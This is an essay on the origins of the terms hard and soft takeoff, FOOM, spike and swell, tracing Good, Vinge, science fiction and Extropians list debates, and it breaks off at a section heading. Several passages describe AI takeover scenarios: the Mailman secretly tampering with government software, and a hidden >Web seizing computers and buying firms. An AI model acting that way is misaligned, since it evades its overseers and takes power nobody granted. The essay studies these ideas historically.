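# Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and FOOM: where the words came from and what they first meant

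## The idea behind the words, and how a word is dated

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. A hard takeoff is very quick, and a soft takeoff lasts years. "FOOM" is a sound-effect word for a fast rise in the capability of one AI. It became a label in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether such a rise was likely. The terms took shape before 2010 in fiction, on mailing lists, in talks and in the papers of a small research organisation, the Singularity Institute. The idea they name is older, and a 1965 paper by I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge are enough to explain it.

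### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a British mathematician, made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on. Good calls this an "intelligence explosion" and says it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

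The first round of improvement follows almost directly from the definition, because a machine that beats every human at everything also beats them at machine design. The paragraph gives no reason why each later round should yield as much as the one before. If the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the designers' ability to find them, the sequence would continue but slow down.

Good had described the idea more concretely three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would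 follow. Good explained in an endnote that "explosive" meant far faster than has ever occurred in any science. He was comparing the speed with past rates and did not specify a length of time, though he expected fields such as medicine to make giant strides every month. His guess for the date was 1978.

Good also considered how the process might fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope of an explosive development would rest on specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

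### Recursive self-improvement

That remedy is a small step towards what later writers call recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains the idea by separating a product from the process that improves it. Natural selection makes cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Biologists divide the history of life around the rare exceptions, such as the appearance of sexual recombination. Each discovery in science and technology helps people make the next, but the human brain has the same structure it had when people invented agriculture. In both cases, the process that makes the improvements has roughly constant power, and its products barely change it. An AI able to understand and rewrite its own source code would remove that separation. A weak AI would achieve nothing by this,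 and Yudkowsky compares it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. If the AI were strong enough, each improvement would increase its ability to make the next.

A letter that Yudkowsky reposted to a mailing list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001) gives a numerical illustration. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, then after one doubling the researchers think twice as fast. The next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years. Yudkowsky wrote that he and others had speculated about this "half-seriously". The series assumes, however, that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each one needs *r* times as much as the last, it takes *r*/2 times as long, and the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years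 when *r* is below 2. At *r* = 2 the doublings arrive every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth, and above 2 they come more and more slowly. All of these cases have the same feedback loop, so knowing that the loop exists is not enough to determine *r*.

Yudkowsky took up a version of this objection in 2008, that each equal gain in intelligence might require exponentially more self-rewriting. He answered that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the human line, and that successive gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. He called this analogic reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions. One commenter on the post replied that improvements to a process yield less as it nears its optimum. Programmers have made sorting algorithms much faster, for example, but that does not mean they will one day sort a list in constant time.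 The commenter conceded that the optimum might be many orders of magnitude away, and the disagreement depends on how far away it is.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. In *The Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He called the change that would follow "the Singularity", the point at which people must discard their old models of the world. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

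Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. The interfaces between people and computers might grow so intimate that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification (IA), in contrast to AI. He thought IA was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Good's machine that designs machines belongs to only one of the four routes. On all of them, greater intelligence then speeds up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

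Vinge's word for the speed of all this is "runaway". He writes of an "exponential runaway" and of the "intellectual runaway" that is the essence of the Singularity. His essay uses "explosion" only in a quotation from Good, and it never uses "takeoff". Good doesn't use "takeoff" in his 1962 chapter or in his 1965 paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine, but that paragraph is a small part of a 58-page paper, so the word could appear elsewhere in it. Vinge later spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. The word may have been useful because a takeoff can be gentle or violent, which is hard to say of an explosion.

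### Four questions to put to each term

Writers who picked up the later words often meant different things by them, and the differences become easier to see with the same four questions put to every term:

1. How long does the change take?
2. How much warning is there?
3. Does it happen in one place or in many?
4. What drives it?

Good discusses duration only by comparison with earlier science. Vinge expects the Singularity to come faster than any technical revolution so far, and asks what the world will look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it arrives. He answers that it will be in the Post-Human era, but admits that he has only analogies to rely on.

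He expects years of warning signs, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace in perhaps eighteen months instead of decades. But he thinks the event that sets off the runaway will probably surprise even the researchers involved, who will protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

In 1962 Good expected the machines to communicate so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He wanted them to end up as a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, to avoid conflict, and he thought an American and a Russian machine would presumably decide to join up. For Vinge, where the change happens depends on the route. An AI project could succeed in one laboratory, whereas a network that wakes up would include machines everywhere, and he imagined that it might seem "as if our artifacts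 as a whole had suddenly wakened". The network's awakening would be both sudden and worldwide, so the speed of the change does not determine where it happens.

Good attributes the change to machines that design machines, while Vinge allows any of his four routes. Vinge also describes a world where the change never happens because people fail to automate the design work behind better hardware. In that world, performance curves level off in the early 2000s, no superhuman intelligence appears, and the result is a golden age that is also an end of progress.

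### First attestations and altered reissues

A word's first attestation is the earliest surviving document in which anyone has found it. Someone may have coined the word earlier, in conversation or in an email that nobody kept. A soundly dated attestation therefore gives the latest possible date for the coinage, and new finds can only move that date earlier.

Good's "intelligence explosion" shows how far apart the dates of an idea, a phrase and its publication can be. In a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traces his paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft in April 1963 and an amended version in May 1964. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the publication to 1965, while some bibliographic records list it as Good (1966). Good had therefore almost certainly written the phrase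 by May 1964. He may have said it in 1962, but the footnote doesn't record the wording of his talks. The idea is older than the phrase. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, has Good describing it in 1959 and quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Dating a word also requires specifying its sense. Yudkowsky's letter credits Vinge with the first use of "Singularity" in futurism, but Vinge's essay quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled John von Neumann talking of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The word is therefore older than Vinge's use of it. But Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, so the sense Vinge gave the word is apparently his own. Ulam was paraphrasing, so von Neumann may not have chosen the word.

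Archived copies can carry later dates than the originals. Yudkowsky's letter appeared in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 and he reposted it in July 2001, but the archive page that preserves the repost carries a software stamp from November 2002. Selections of posts are worse, because they also leave messages out. The Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists, discussed Vinge's Singularity from 6 to 19 September 1998, and a web page of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) holds 15 messages from that exchange. The first is a repost of a message Hal Finney had sent on 21 July, so anyone who relied on its September date would place his remarks seven weeks late. A word's absence from 15 selected posts is also poor evidence that nobody on the list was using it.

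Reissues can change a text's wording. Vinge's essay circulates in several versions, and two of them have the same headnote, which mentions the symposium and a "slightly changed version" in the *Whole Earth Review*, so it doesn't show which is which. The fuller of the two has an abstract and a sentence on Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes happen "in a matter of hours". The other, *Technological Singularity* (1993), lacks both and is probably the magazine text. Both include Vinge's remark that the old rules may go "in the blink of an eye". A third copy, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), has a different headnote that points to NASA's published proceedings.

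Dating words from the 2008 debate takes even more care, because later editions changed some of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an ebook from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes Yudkowsky's post on self-improvement described above, dated 23 June 2008 and titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The post's original title was "Optimization and the Singularity", as a later reading-group notice, *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization and the Singularity*, confirms. In the opening paragraph, the ebook also replaces "Singularity" with "Intelligence Explosion" in the phrases "the latest Singularity debate" and "my views of the Singularity". Another edition, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, omits that paragraph. The ebook's foreword mentions "minor updates, corrections" but doesn't identify which words are new. MIRI was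 formerly called the Singularity Institute, and the name change may explain the substitution, though that is a guess. A reissue of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, is dated 2001 but includes a line about the institute's former name, which must have been added later.

The ebook is a good guide to the arguments, but not to the order in which the two men made them, since it opens with a post of 12 November and puts the June post in chapter 11. Blog posts were also edited after publication. In the comments on a post of 16 November, Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had just reworded a sentence Yudkowsky objected to, and then that he had edited the post's list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions.

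## Science fiction about sudden and gradual transitions

Science-fiction writers described fast and slow transitions before anyone had agreed on names for them. People who argued about the Singularity on mailing lists in the 1990s had read many of the same stories and cited them by title, so the plots are a fair guide to what they had in mind. Vinge wrote three of the five most relevant stories, and the other two are Greg Bear's "Blood Music" and Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction".

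### A slow rise and a fast one in "True Names"

Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* describes two transitions. The slow one belongs to a program known on the network as the Mailman. About ten years before the action, a team at the US National Security Agency wrote a small program to protect computer systems automatically. They designed it to live inside larger systems and "gradually grow in power and awareness", whatever mistakes the operators made. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody apparently left a copy behind, and it grew for years, partly by design and partly because the networks around it became more powerful.

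Hardly anyone notices the Mailman's rise. By the time the government starts to look, the Mailman has altered the software that allocates federal resources, and about thirty percent of the decision modules that officials can check show tampering. Officials discover this mostly by luck, because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission kept their main records on paper. The Mailman thinks slowly, needing hours of processing to sustain seconds of self-awareness, and it has had only fifteen or twenty hours of humanlike consciousness when the heroes destroy it. Its rise takes years and still catches nearly everyone unprepared, so a long transition need not come with much warning.

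The fast transition happens to two human hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, who chase the Mailman by taking over computers. In the battle that follows, they and one of the Mailman's defence programs seize virtually all the connected computing power in the world. Telephones freeze, and nearly a billion people watch blank screens. Mr. Slippery can now see every piece of debris within a million kilometres of Earth. The defence program tells him that without his new powers he would have died a dozen times in "the last thousand seconds", which suggests that the whole rise has taken about a quarter of an hour. It feels longer to him, and when Erythrina hesitates for two seconds after he asks for her address, the wait is "a hellish eon".

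The two hackers rise by taking over more hardware. Neither redesigns a mind, and their growth stops when no machines are left to take, whereas Good's machines would keep designing better successors. The pair then give most of the power back. But Erythrina has learned to adapt the Mailman's program to hold a human personality, and each time she visits the network she copies a little more of herself into the program. Her second rise will be slow, and by the end of the story only Mr. Slippery knows about it.

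### Sudden changes in "Blood Music" and Vinge's novels

Bear published "Blood Music" in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. According to EBSCO's *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, a bioengineer named Vergil Ulam alters white blood cells without permission to work as computers. His employer fires him, and he injects himself with the cells. They become conscious, learn to communicate and transform his body. His friend Edward Milligan recognises the danger and kills him. In the novel, the change still spreads across North America.

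This transition begins in one man's body, without a computer in the usual sense, and at first only he and a friend understand it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* describes it as biological technology setting off a very rapid change from human to posthuman.

The estimate of "a matter of hours" comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, listed the story under hard takeoff. Those hours can only cover the last stage, though. Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music*, a notice of the 1985 novel, mentions computing bacteria as intelligent as mice before Ulam's boss shuts the research down, so Bear's cells reach animal-level intelligence in a laboratory before Ulam injects himself. The transition is longer if measured from the mouse stage than from the point when the cells surpass their host.

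In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) the transition happens offstage. According to Kirkus Reviews, humans "suddenly and inexplicably" vanish in the 23rd century after various wars and leaps in technology. The characters missed the event because they were inside "bobbles", spherical force fields in which time stands still, and some of them come out 50 million years later. They argue over whether aliens, ecological collapse or nuclear war emptied the Earth. Vinge hints that humanity developed beyond recognition and left. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the planet as "like an abandoned playground".

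The vanishing seems sudden to anyone who leaves a bobble and finds nobody there. Those who lived through it may have had years of warning, since the wars and the leaps in technology came first. The survivors can tell from the empty planet that the change was complete, but they have little evidence of how quickly it happened.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is set in a galaxy where physical law sets a different limit on intelligence in each region. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, read the novel in February 1993. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he admires these "zones of thought" as a clever solution to the problem of writing science fiction in the face of the Singularity. If superhuman minds can exist only in some regions, human characters can still have adventures in the others.

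The novel still opens with a takeoff. Researchers at a remote laboratory revive an ancient archive, and a hostile intelligence grows almost unnoticed inside their network for days before it breaks out. A few of them suspect it and try to escape. As in "Blood Music", the takeoff starts in a single laboratory, but here the researchers wake a mind that existed long before them, so it doesn't have to improve itself from human level.

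### A lifetime of small steps in "The Gentle Seduction"

Stiegler's story appeared in *Analog* in 1989 and follows a woman who is wary of technology. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists what enters her life step by step: headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality. Each breakthrough worries her until she tries it, and then the worry no longer seems to matter. The change comes from devices invented by many people, not from a laboratory accident, and she accepts them one at a time because each is useful.

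A character in the story predicts that it will take "at least a hundred years for us to get to Singularity". In a forum thread started by JumpCrisscross, *The Gentle Seduction*, a reader calculated that 37 years after publication the woman would be only in her early sixties. If the prediction held, she would be about 125 when the Singularity came. Without rejuvenation, no single person could live through the whole transition and describe it. Dr. Dobb's' *Marc Stiegler's Gentle Seduction* introduces the story as one of "the hours, the days, the years, and the billennia", so the changes continue long after any date one might pick for the Singularity.

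Unlike the officials in "True Names" and most of the researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, she notices everything. But noticing gives her little control, because she never has a strong reason to refuse any single step. Some readers found this sinister, and one complained in the discussion *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010) that the author seemed to think people with other priorities "just need re-education". A gradual transition leaves people time to object, but they don't necessarily choose it freely.

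### Where "Singularity" first appeared

Vinge used the word "Singularity" in his fiction, so it is easy to credit the fiction with inventing it, as members of the Extropians list did in 1996. On 30 November, Hal Finney replied to Yudkowsky's proposal for a letter introducing newcomers to the Singularity. He wrote that Vinge had invented the term in *Marooned in Realtime*, and that the runaway in the novel mostly involved a group mind, with people able to interact directly at the mental level. This fit poorly with Extropian ideas, which tended to picture augmented individuals.

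Yudkowsky thought that the credit might be wrong, because he had first met the idea in Vinge's postscript to a story that Yudkowsky called "Run, Bookworm, Run!". Damien Sullivan, another list member, quoted Yudkowsky's correction the next day and agreed with it. The story, about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, is actually titled "Bookworm, Run!". It came out in March 1966, but Vinge may have written the postscript for a later reprint. The order in which Yudkowsky read the two texts also doesn't show which appeared first.

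In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". That piece appeared more than three years before *Marooned in Realtime*, so the 2009 review *Murder in deep time* is also mistaken in calling the novel the book that introduces the idea, unless it means the first book to do so. Stiegler was also using the word three years after the novel. The copyright page of his story collection, *The Gentle Seduction* (1990), dates a piece called "Hypermedia and the Singularity" to 1989.

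If list members who knew Vinge's work well could get the source of his best-known word wrong, a general belief that the takeoff terms come from science fiction is weak evidence without a dated text.

### Did fiction coin "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff"?

No story published before 1998 has been found that contains "hard takeoff" or "soft takeoff". Only a full-text search of the period's magazines and novels could rule one out, but for now the claim that science fiction introduced the terms has no support. The stories that portray a takeoff most vividly also do not use the word where it would fit best. When Erythrina explains the Mailman's rise, for example, she says that "Over the years it slowly grew".

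Critics now freely use "takeoff" for these stories, which may be one source of the belief. The Singularity entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in a version updated in 2023, refers to works that "do not proceed to the actual takeoff point", but it credits no story with coining the phrase.

The earliest known use of "hard take-off" in fiction is in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003). In the novel, a visiting fleet called the Festival arrives above a backward colony and supplies it with machines that copy any object on demand. *Too Close to the Blowtorch of Progress* (Appell, 2025) reproduces the passage in which "a hard take-off singularity" tears up social systems and economies "like an artillery barrage". The old order breaks down "within days", according to the review in Strange Horizons.

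Stross means an economic upheaval here. The colonists' intelligence doesn't rise, and the novel's AI singularity took place long before the story begins. "Hard" describes how quickly and violently the change strikes unprepared people. The technology comes from outside, fully developed, so the passage has no improving machine and no human-level starting point. A reader who knew the term only from this novel would understand it more loosely than Vinge used it in 2005.

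The passage defines a singularity as a historical cusp at which the rate of change goes exponential, but it doesn't explain "hard take-off". It also mentions an "Extropian dissident underground", so Stross evidently knew of the Extropians. He most likely borrowed a term already in use among people who discussed the Singularity, which would make the novel evidence of the term's spread. Stross hyphenates the word, so a search for the term needs to cover both "take-off" and "takeoff".

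According to Wikipedia's article on *Singularity Sky*, Stross wrote the novel in the late 1990s and later changed its title from *Festival of Fools*. The phrase could date from that draft, or he could have added it in revision. Only a dated manuscript would settle the question, so 2003 is the date to use until one appears.

Stross (2005) titled the first part of *Accelerando*, published that July, "Slow Takeoff". The later post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* notes that a decade passes between each chapter and the next, beginning around 2020. Two months after the book came out, Vinge gave it as an example of a soft takeoff. "Soft" suggests a gentle outcome as well as a slow pace, but the changes in *Accelerando* go as far as turning the solar system into a giant computer. The part title is therefore evidence that a novelist was using "takeoff" for the idea in 2005,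 but not evidence for the phrase "soft takeoff".

### What the mailing lists took from the stories

Members of the Extropians list mostly used the stories as examples to reason with. In September 1998, Hanson complained there that many people expected a big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky replied on 11 September that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to examine for flaws. He said debate needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge, and he listed seven stories that had one: "True Names", "Blood Music", "Mother of Storms", "A Fire Upon the Deep", "Mindkiller", "The Gentle Seduction" and "Marooned in Realtime". He said the afterword to the "Bookworm" story, where he had first met the idea, would be very hard to debate without such examples.

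He had a point, because a story's author has to commit to specifics. Bear had to decide where the intelligent cells begin and who finds out. A reader of "True Names" can ask whether the world's networks would have enough spare capacity to turn two people into gods, and the answer is relevant to how fast such a rise could be. Vinge's general statement that greater intelligence speeds up progress is much harder to test this way.

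The weakness is that the author also chooses the result. In the 2010 discussion of Stiegler's story, one reader borrowed a comparison from the novelist Ursula Le Guin: predictive science fiction is like feeding rats huge doses of one substance and always concluding that it causes cancer. Another replied that writers who take one change to extremes are usually exploring human nature or their own society, not trying to predict anything. On either view, the seven plots are no evidence that a fast transition is more likely than a slow one, and Yudkowsky didn't claim they were. In the same message, he listed six topics that he thought the question depended on, including the progress of computing, the dynamics of a self-improving AI and the reactions of human society.

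Some list members took the Singularity to be a point beyond which people cannot understand events. In December 1996 Sullivan tested this definition against two of Vinge's stories set after the Singularity, "Original Sin" and "Just Peace". The humans in them seem more or less unaugmented, but their tools make no sense. He asked whether the Singularity was supposed to be incomprehensible even to someone who had grown up after it. The answer depended on how list members chose to define the word.

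The same goes for speed. Finney had pointed out in the 1996 exchange that if everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, progress might be ten times faster by the calendar, but people would feel no change of pace. Mr. Slippery's quarter of an hour is therefore very short for the officials trying to kill him and very long for him. The transition in "Blood Music" takes hours, or much longer if the mouse-level cells count as part of it. A story can leave this open, but a definition of "hard" or "soft" has to specify whose clock to use and when to start it.

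## "Spike" and "swell" on the Extropians mailing list, 1996 to 1998

By October 1997, members of the Extropians list were calling a fast transition a "spike" and a slow one a "swell". In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen, who expected a spike, described the difference between them, and Anders Sandberg, who expected a swell, accepted his description. Both men expected people to become superintelligent by working closely with computers, the route Vinge called IA, and were not thinking mainly of an AI that rewrites itself.

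The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation headed by Max More, ran the list. Its members included Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky, along with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The list began in 1991 or 1992 as a private forum. The public archive starts in July 1996, and *History/archive of list* quotes the message of 25 July that announced the archive's web address. The argument about the spike seems to have begun a few months earlier.

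### Clemmensen's three phases

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) argued that technical progress grows exponentially because people use tools to make better tools, and that occasional inventions such as movable type or the computer raise the rate of growth. He expected a further invention to produce the equivalent of many such jumps in quick succession. He conceded that the resulting curve would not be a true mathematical singularity, but thought it would rise so fast that the difference wouldn't matter.

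He considered four technologies that might set this off: machines that build other machines atom by atom, genetic engineering, neural implants and AI. He expected it to come from something more modest, a collaboration between a computer system and one or more people. The computer would store, retrieve and display information and do the calculations, while the people set goals, recognised patterns and made decisions. This needed no breakthrough in the study of the mind, and each tool developed along the way would be useful immediately. The display could resemble a flight simulator or the game *Doom*, and people would enter their decisions with a joystick and a microphone. The hard part was software that could turn a technical problem into a picture people could act on.

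The Singularity begins when such a collaboration becomes modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Clemmensen defines intelligence here as "technical creativity", so the new entity is by definition good at improving the technology it consists of. It then grows in three phases:

1. **Software.** The entity rewrites its own programs until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, which is probably the whole internet. This takes a few hours at most. Clemmensen calls the result the ">Web".
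2. **Manufacturing.** The >Web still has little control over physical things, so it buys controlling interests in suitable companies, orders new machine tools and more computers, and uses the tools to build further tools. A planner of human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this. The >Web might need only hours, because it can search all public data for the firms with the best equipment or the emptiest order books.
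3. **Everything afterwards.** The entity might build nanotechnology directly, or first build the machinery for it. Clemmensen makes no prediction, because its growth is by then "literally beyond human comprehension".

Elsewhere the paper allows several weeks for the whole transition, during which people would have to keep producing power and delivering food. In October 1997 Yudkowsky argued that the step from the >Web to whatever came next could take much less than two weeks if the network included any protein-synthesising machines.

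Clemmensen's timeline begins when the entity has already passed human level. The years of work on displays and programming tools come before that, just as the mouse-level cells in "Blood Music" come before the few hours of rapid change. His figure for the first phase also assumes that better software could make the internet's existing computers vastly more intelligent, and he doesn't estimate how large that gain could be. People might get no warning, since the entity could choose to stay hidden. They would then see several technologies mature at the same time without knowing why.

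### Hanson's objection in September 1996

Hanson directly challenged the paper's weakest point, the step from one improvement to the next. List members had been discussing whether a superintelligence would send probes to other stars. Clemmensen thought it would not, because it would think so fast that anything a probe sent back would arrive too late to be worth the material. On 22 September he explained why he expected such speed. People can't do much to improve themselves, because nobody understands the basics of human cognition. But people understand computers, so a superintelligence that was partly a computer could understand and reprogram itself, which he thought would probably start "a rapid feedback process".

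Hanson replied the next day that people understand the basics of the world economy and can improve it, yet this doesn't lead to explosive improvement, because good changes are hard to find and each one usually helps only a little. Clemmensen seemed to him to be imagining a long series of easily found "big wins". Hanson allowed that this could be right if human minds were rather badly designed, but he thought they might be better designed than Clemmensen supposed.

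Clemmensen called the analogy inappropriate. He wrote that engineers understand computers much better than anyone understands the economy, and that computers' capability had doubled every 18 months for about 30 years, so good changes were not hard to find. Software tool makers already used their own tools to build the next generation, and computer makers did the same with their machines. He considered these primitive versions of the entity he had in mind, but their parts did not yet work together closely enough for a runaway.

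This evidence supports Hanson's view at least as much as Clemmensen's. If computers had been helping to design computers for decades and the doubling time had stayed at 18 months, that feedback had produced steady exponential growth without a runaway. Clemmensen needed a reason why tighter integration would shorten the doubling time, and the 30-year trend could not provide one.

Hanson accepted that the doublings would probably continue, but he doubted that their pace depended much on how clever the researchers were. He argued that firms would pay a higher premium for IQ if it mattered that much, and would hire many more researchers if their number did. He thought that good ideas were plentiful, that the main expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out, and that the size of the world computer market determined how much of that work got done. He added that people had tried forming tightly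 integrated groups devoted to improving themselves, with poor success, though he gave no examples. He expected uploads and AIs to make mental work more productive and the economy grow faster, but he did not expect "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

The argument from hiring has a gap. A firm stops hiring when the next researcher would cost more than he or she brings in. This shows what one more researcher is worth at current wages, but not what would happen if research labour became thousands of times cheaper, or if the researchers were more intelligent than any person a firm could hire. Hanson's point about grunge work is stronger, because even a very intelligent machine would have to run trials, some of which take time however clever the experimenter is.

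By 3 October Hanson had narrowed the dispute to one question, how fast things would change. He wrote that both men had long agreed that feedback exists, and that every kind of growth involves it, including the slow growth of the centuries before factories. He complained that Clemmensen kept repeating that the change would be faster without saying why. Hanson compared AI with the wider economy again when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008.

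### The exchange of May 1998

Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had already objected to Clemmensen's picture in the same month as Hanson. In a passage that Clemmensen quoted on 10 September 1996, Sandberg made fun of the standard scenario, in which a workstation at MIT transcends during the night and takes over the world. He expected minds of below-human, human and slightly superhuman ability to come before a superintelligence. People would then have some idea of what to expect, unless growth was very fast and uncontrolled. The superintelligence would also have to live among many other capable beings.

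The two men returned to the subject in May 1998, in a thread about whether AIs or enhanced humans would come first. Paul Hughes asked Clemmensen whether he really meant that only one intelligence would remain. Clemmensen replied on 6 May that he did, but that it was one possibility among many. His paper had picked one position, without explaining the alternatives, on each of three scales: the number of people who start the change, its rate, and the number of superhuman minds that exist afterwards. He gave an AI with no human component almost no chance of being first. He thought one person with a computer was most likely, but a small group in a laboratory or a larger group, such as "an internet mailing list", was also possible.

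He also offered a new analogy, comparing the computing power already on the internet to a liquid cooled below its freezing point. Such a liquid can stay liquid until someone drops in a seed crystal, and then it freezes all at once. The crystal stood for a piece of software that nobody had yet written.

Sandberg replied on 8 May that he was very sceptical that a single breakthrough would leave "everybody but the initiator in the dust". He argued that nothing like that had happened before, and that even a device that helped people build better devices would run into limits in other fields. A system for designing software, for example, might improve quickly until its user interface held it back, and further progress would then need better interface design. No single person knows enough to build a car from scratch, which takes mining, refining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and more, but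 thousands of people together do. He thought a superintelligence would need a similar range of skills, with whole communities testing different solutions in parallel. He still expected the process to be very fast by historical standards, but thought it would take perhaps a few years because new hardware takes time to build, mistakes set work back, and people sleep for a third of the day.

On 9 May Clemmensen summarised the two positions on his three scales:

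| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | "Historically rapid", perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, perhaps with people inside it who seem to act independently | Probably many |

Sandberg called this a good summary. Clemmensen had put a question mark after his figure of a decade, and Sandberg did not correct it, although he had written "a few years" the day before. So the swell never had an exact length; for both men it only had to be long enough for many people to take part.

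Clemmensen then tried to find the assumption that separated them. A spike requires someone to discover a way of amplifying intelligence that makes the next such discovery quick. A human-computer collaboration would have to gain a lot of intelligence before anyone had solved the field's other hard problems. It could then work out what was limiting it and remove that limit, perhaps by solving some of those problems itself.

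On the swell view, those problems really are hard, and people must solve many of them first. A better interface might make its users modestly more intelligent, but not enough for interface specialists to make a discovery about computer networks. The interface would spread to other laboratories, and a group that already knew about networks would use it to make the next advance. Each gain would then be small, need a lot of outside help, or face some other limit on its speed.

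Sandberg agreed and put the difference more simply. A spike, he said, needs a technique that raises general intelligence, so that its users quickly pick up the skills for a new field. If the techniques mostly improve particular skills, the result is a swell. He asked how easy it would be to learn all of nanotechnology just to get around a hardware problem, and suggested that it might be quicker to give the new tools to trained nanotechnologists. He saw a difficulty for his own side too, since the tools might become so personal over time that their owners couldn't simply hand them over.

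Whether a spike happens therefore depends on how long a newly enhanced mind takes to become an expert in the next field it needs. A small group can do without the rest of the research community if that takes an afternoon, but even a very intelligent group does better to involve other people if it takes years. The two men made clear where they disagreed, but they could not settle who was right because neither had evidence about minds more intelligent than any human.

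Clemmensen admitted that past experience favoured the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical user interface had all amplified human intelligence without causing a spike. He argued that a spike can happen only once, so the absence of earlier ones proves nothing. Sandberg granted that no past technique had been as powerful as the ones they were imagining. But Clemmensen's argument is not a positive reason to expect a spike, and a one-time event is hard to test in advance.

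### How "spike" joined speed to place

Clemmensen had combined suddenness with a small starting group before he drew up his three scales. The earliest known message to pair "spike" and "swell" is his reply of 4 October 1997 to a list member who asked what Broderick's book *The Spike* was about. He described a spike as an abrupt change from the present civilisation to its successor, "probably starting with a small group of people". A swell would involve more people early on and take longer. The small group was only probable in this message, but it was part of the summary in May 1998.

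On 6 May 1998 Hughes quoted an earlier message in which Clemmensen argued that the first superintelligence would improve so rapidly that it would take over the world before a second could appear. A rise that takes days gives nobody else time to catch up, while over ten years the techniques spread and many people end up with them. In December 1996 Peter McCluskey, another list member, wrote that the more sudden the transition, the easier it was to imagine one person deciding between a friendly future and a hostile one. McCluskey found this motivating, but Sandberg, who quoted the passage, guessed that it would make 95 per cent of people passive, because responsibility on that scale is frightening.

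Speed does not strictly require a small group, though. Vinge's waking network would be both sudden and worldwide, and Clemmensen allowed that a whole mailing list might start a spike. The >Web is in one "place" only in the sense that one person or team starts it and one mind controls the result. Physically, it runs on computers all over the world within hours, like the crystal spreading through the liquid.

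Anyone who uses "spike" in Clemmensen's sense is therefore making at least three claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. In February 2001 Sandberg distinguished "swell" from "spike" without mentioning speed. For a playful list of subscribers' "isms", he defined "Sandbergism" as the belief in a "swell" involving much of society, as opposed to a "spike" involving one or a few agents.

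### Broderick's book and its different "Spike"

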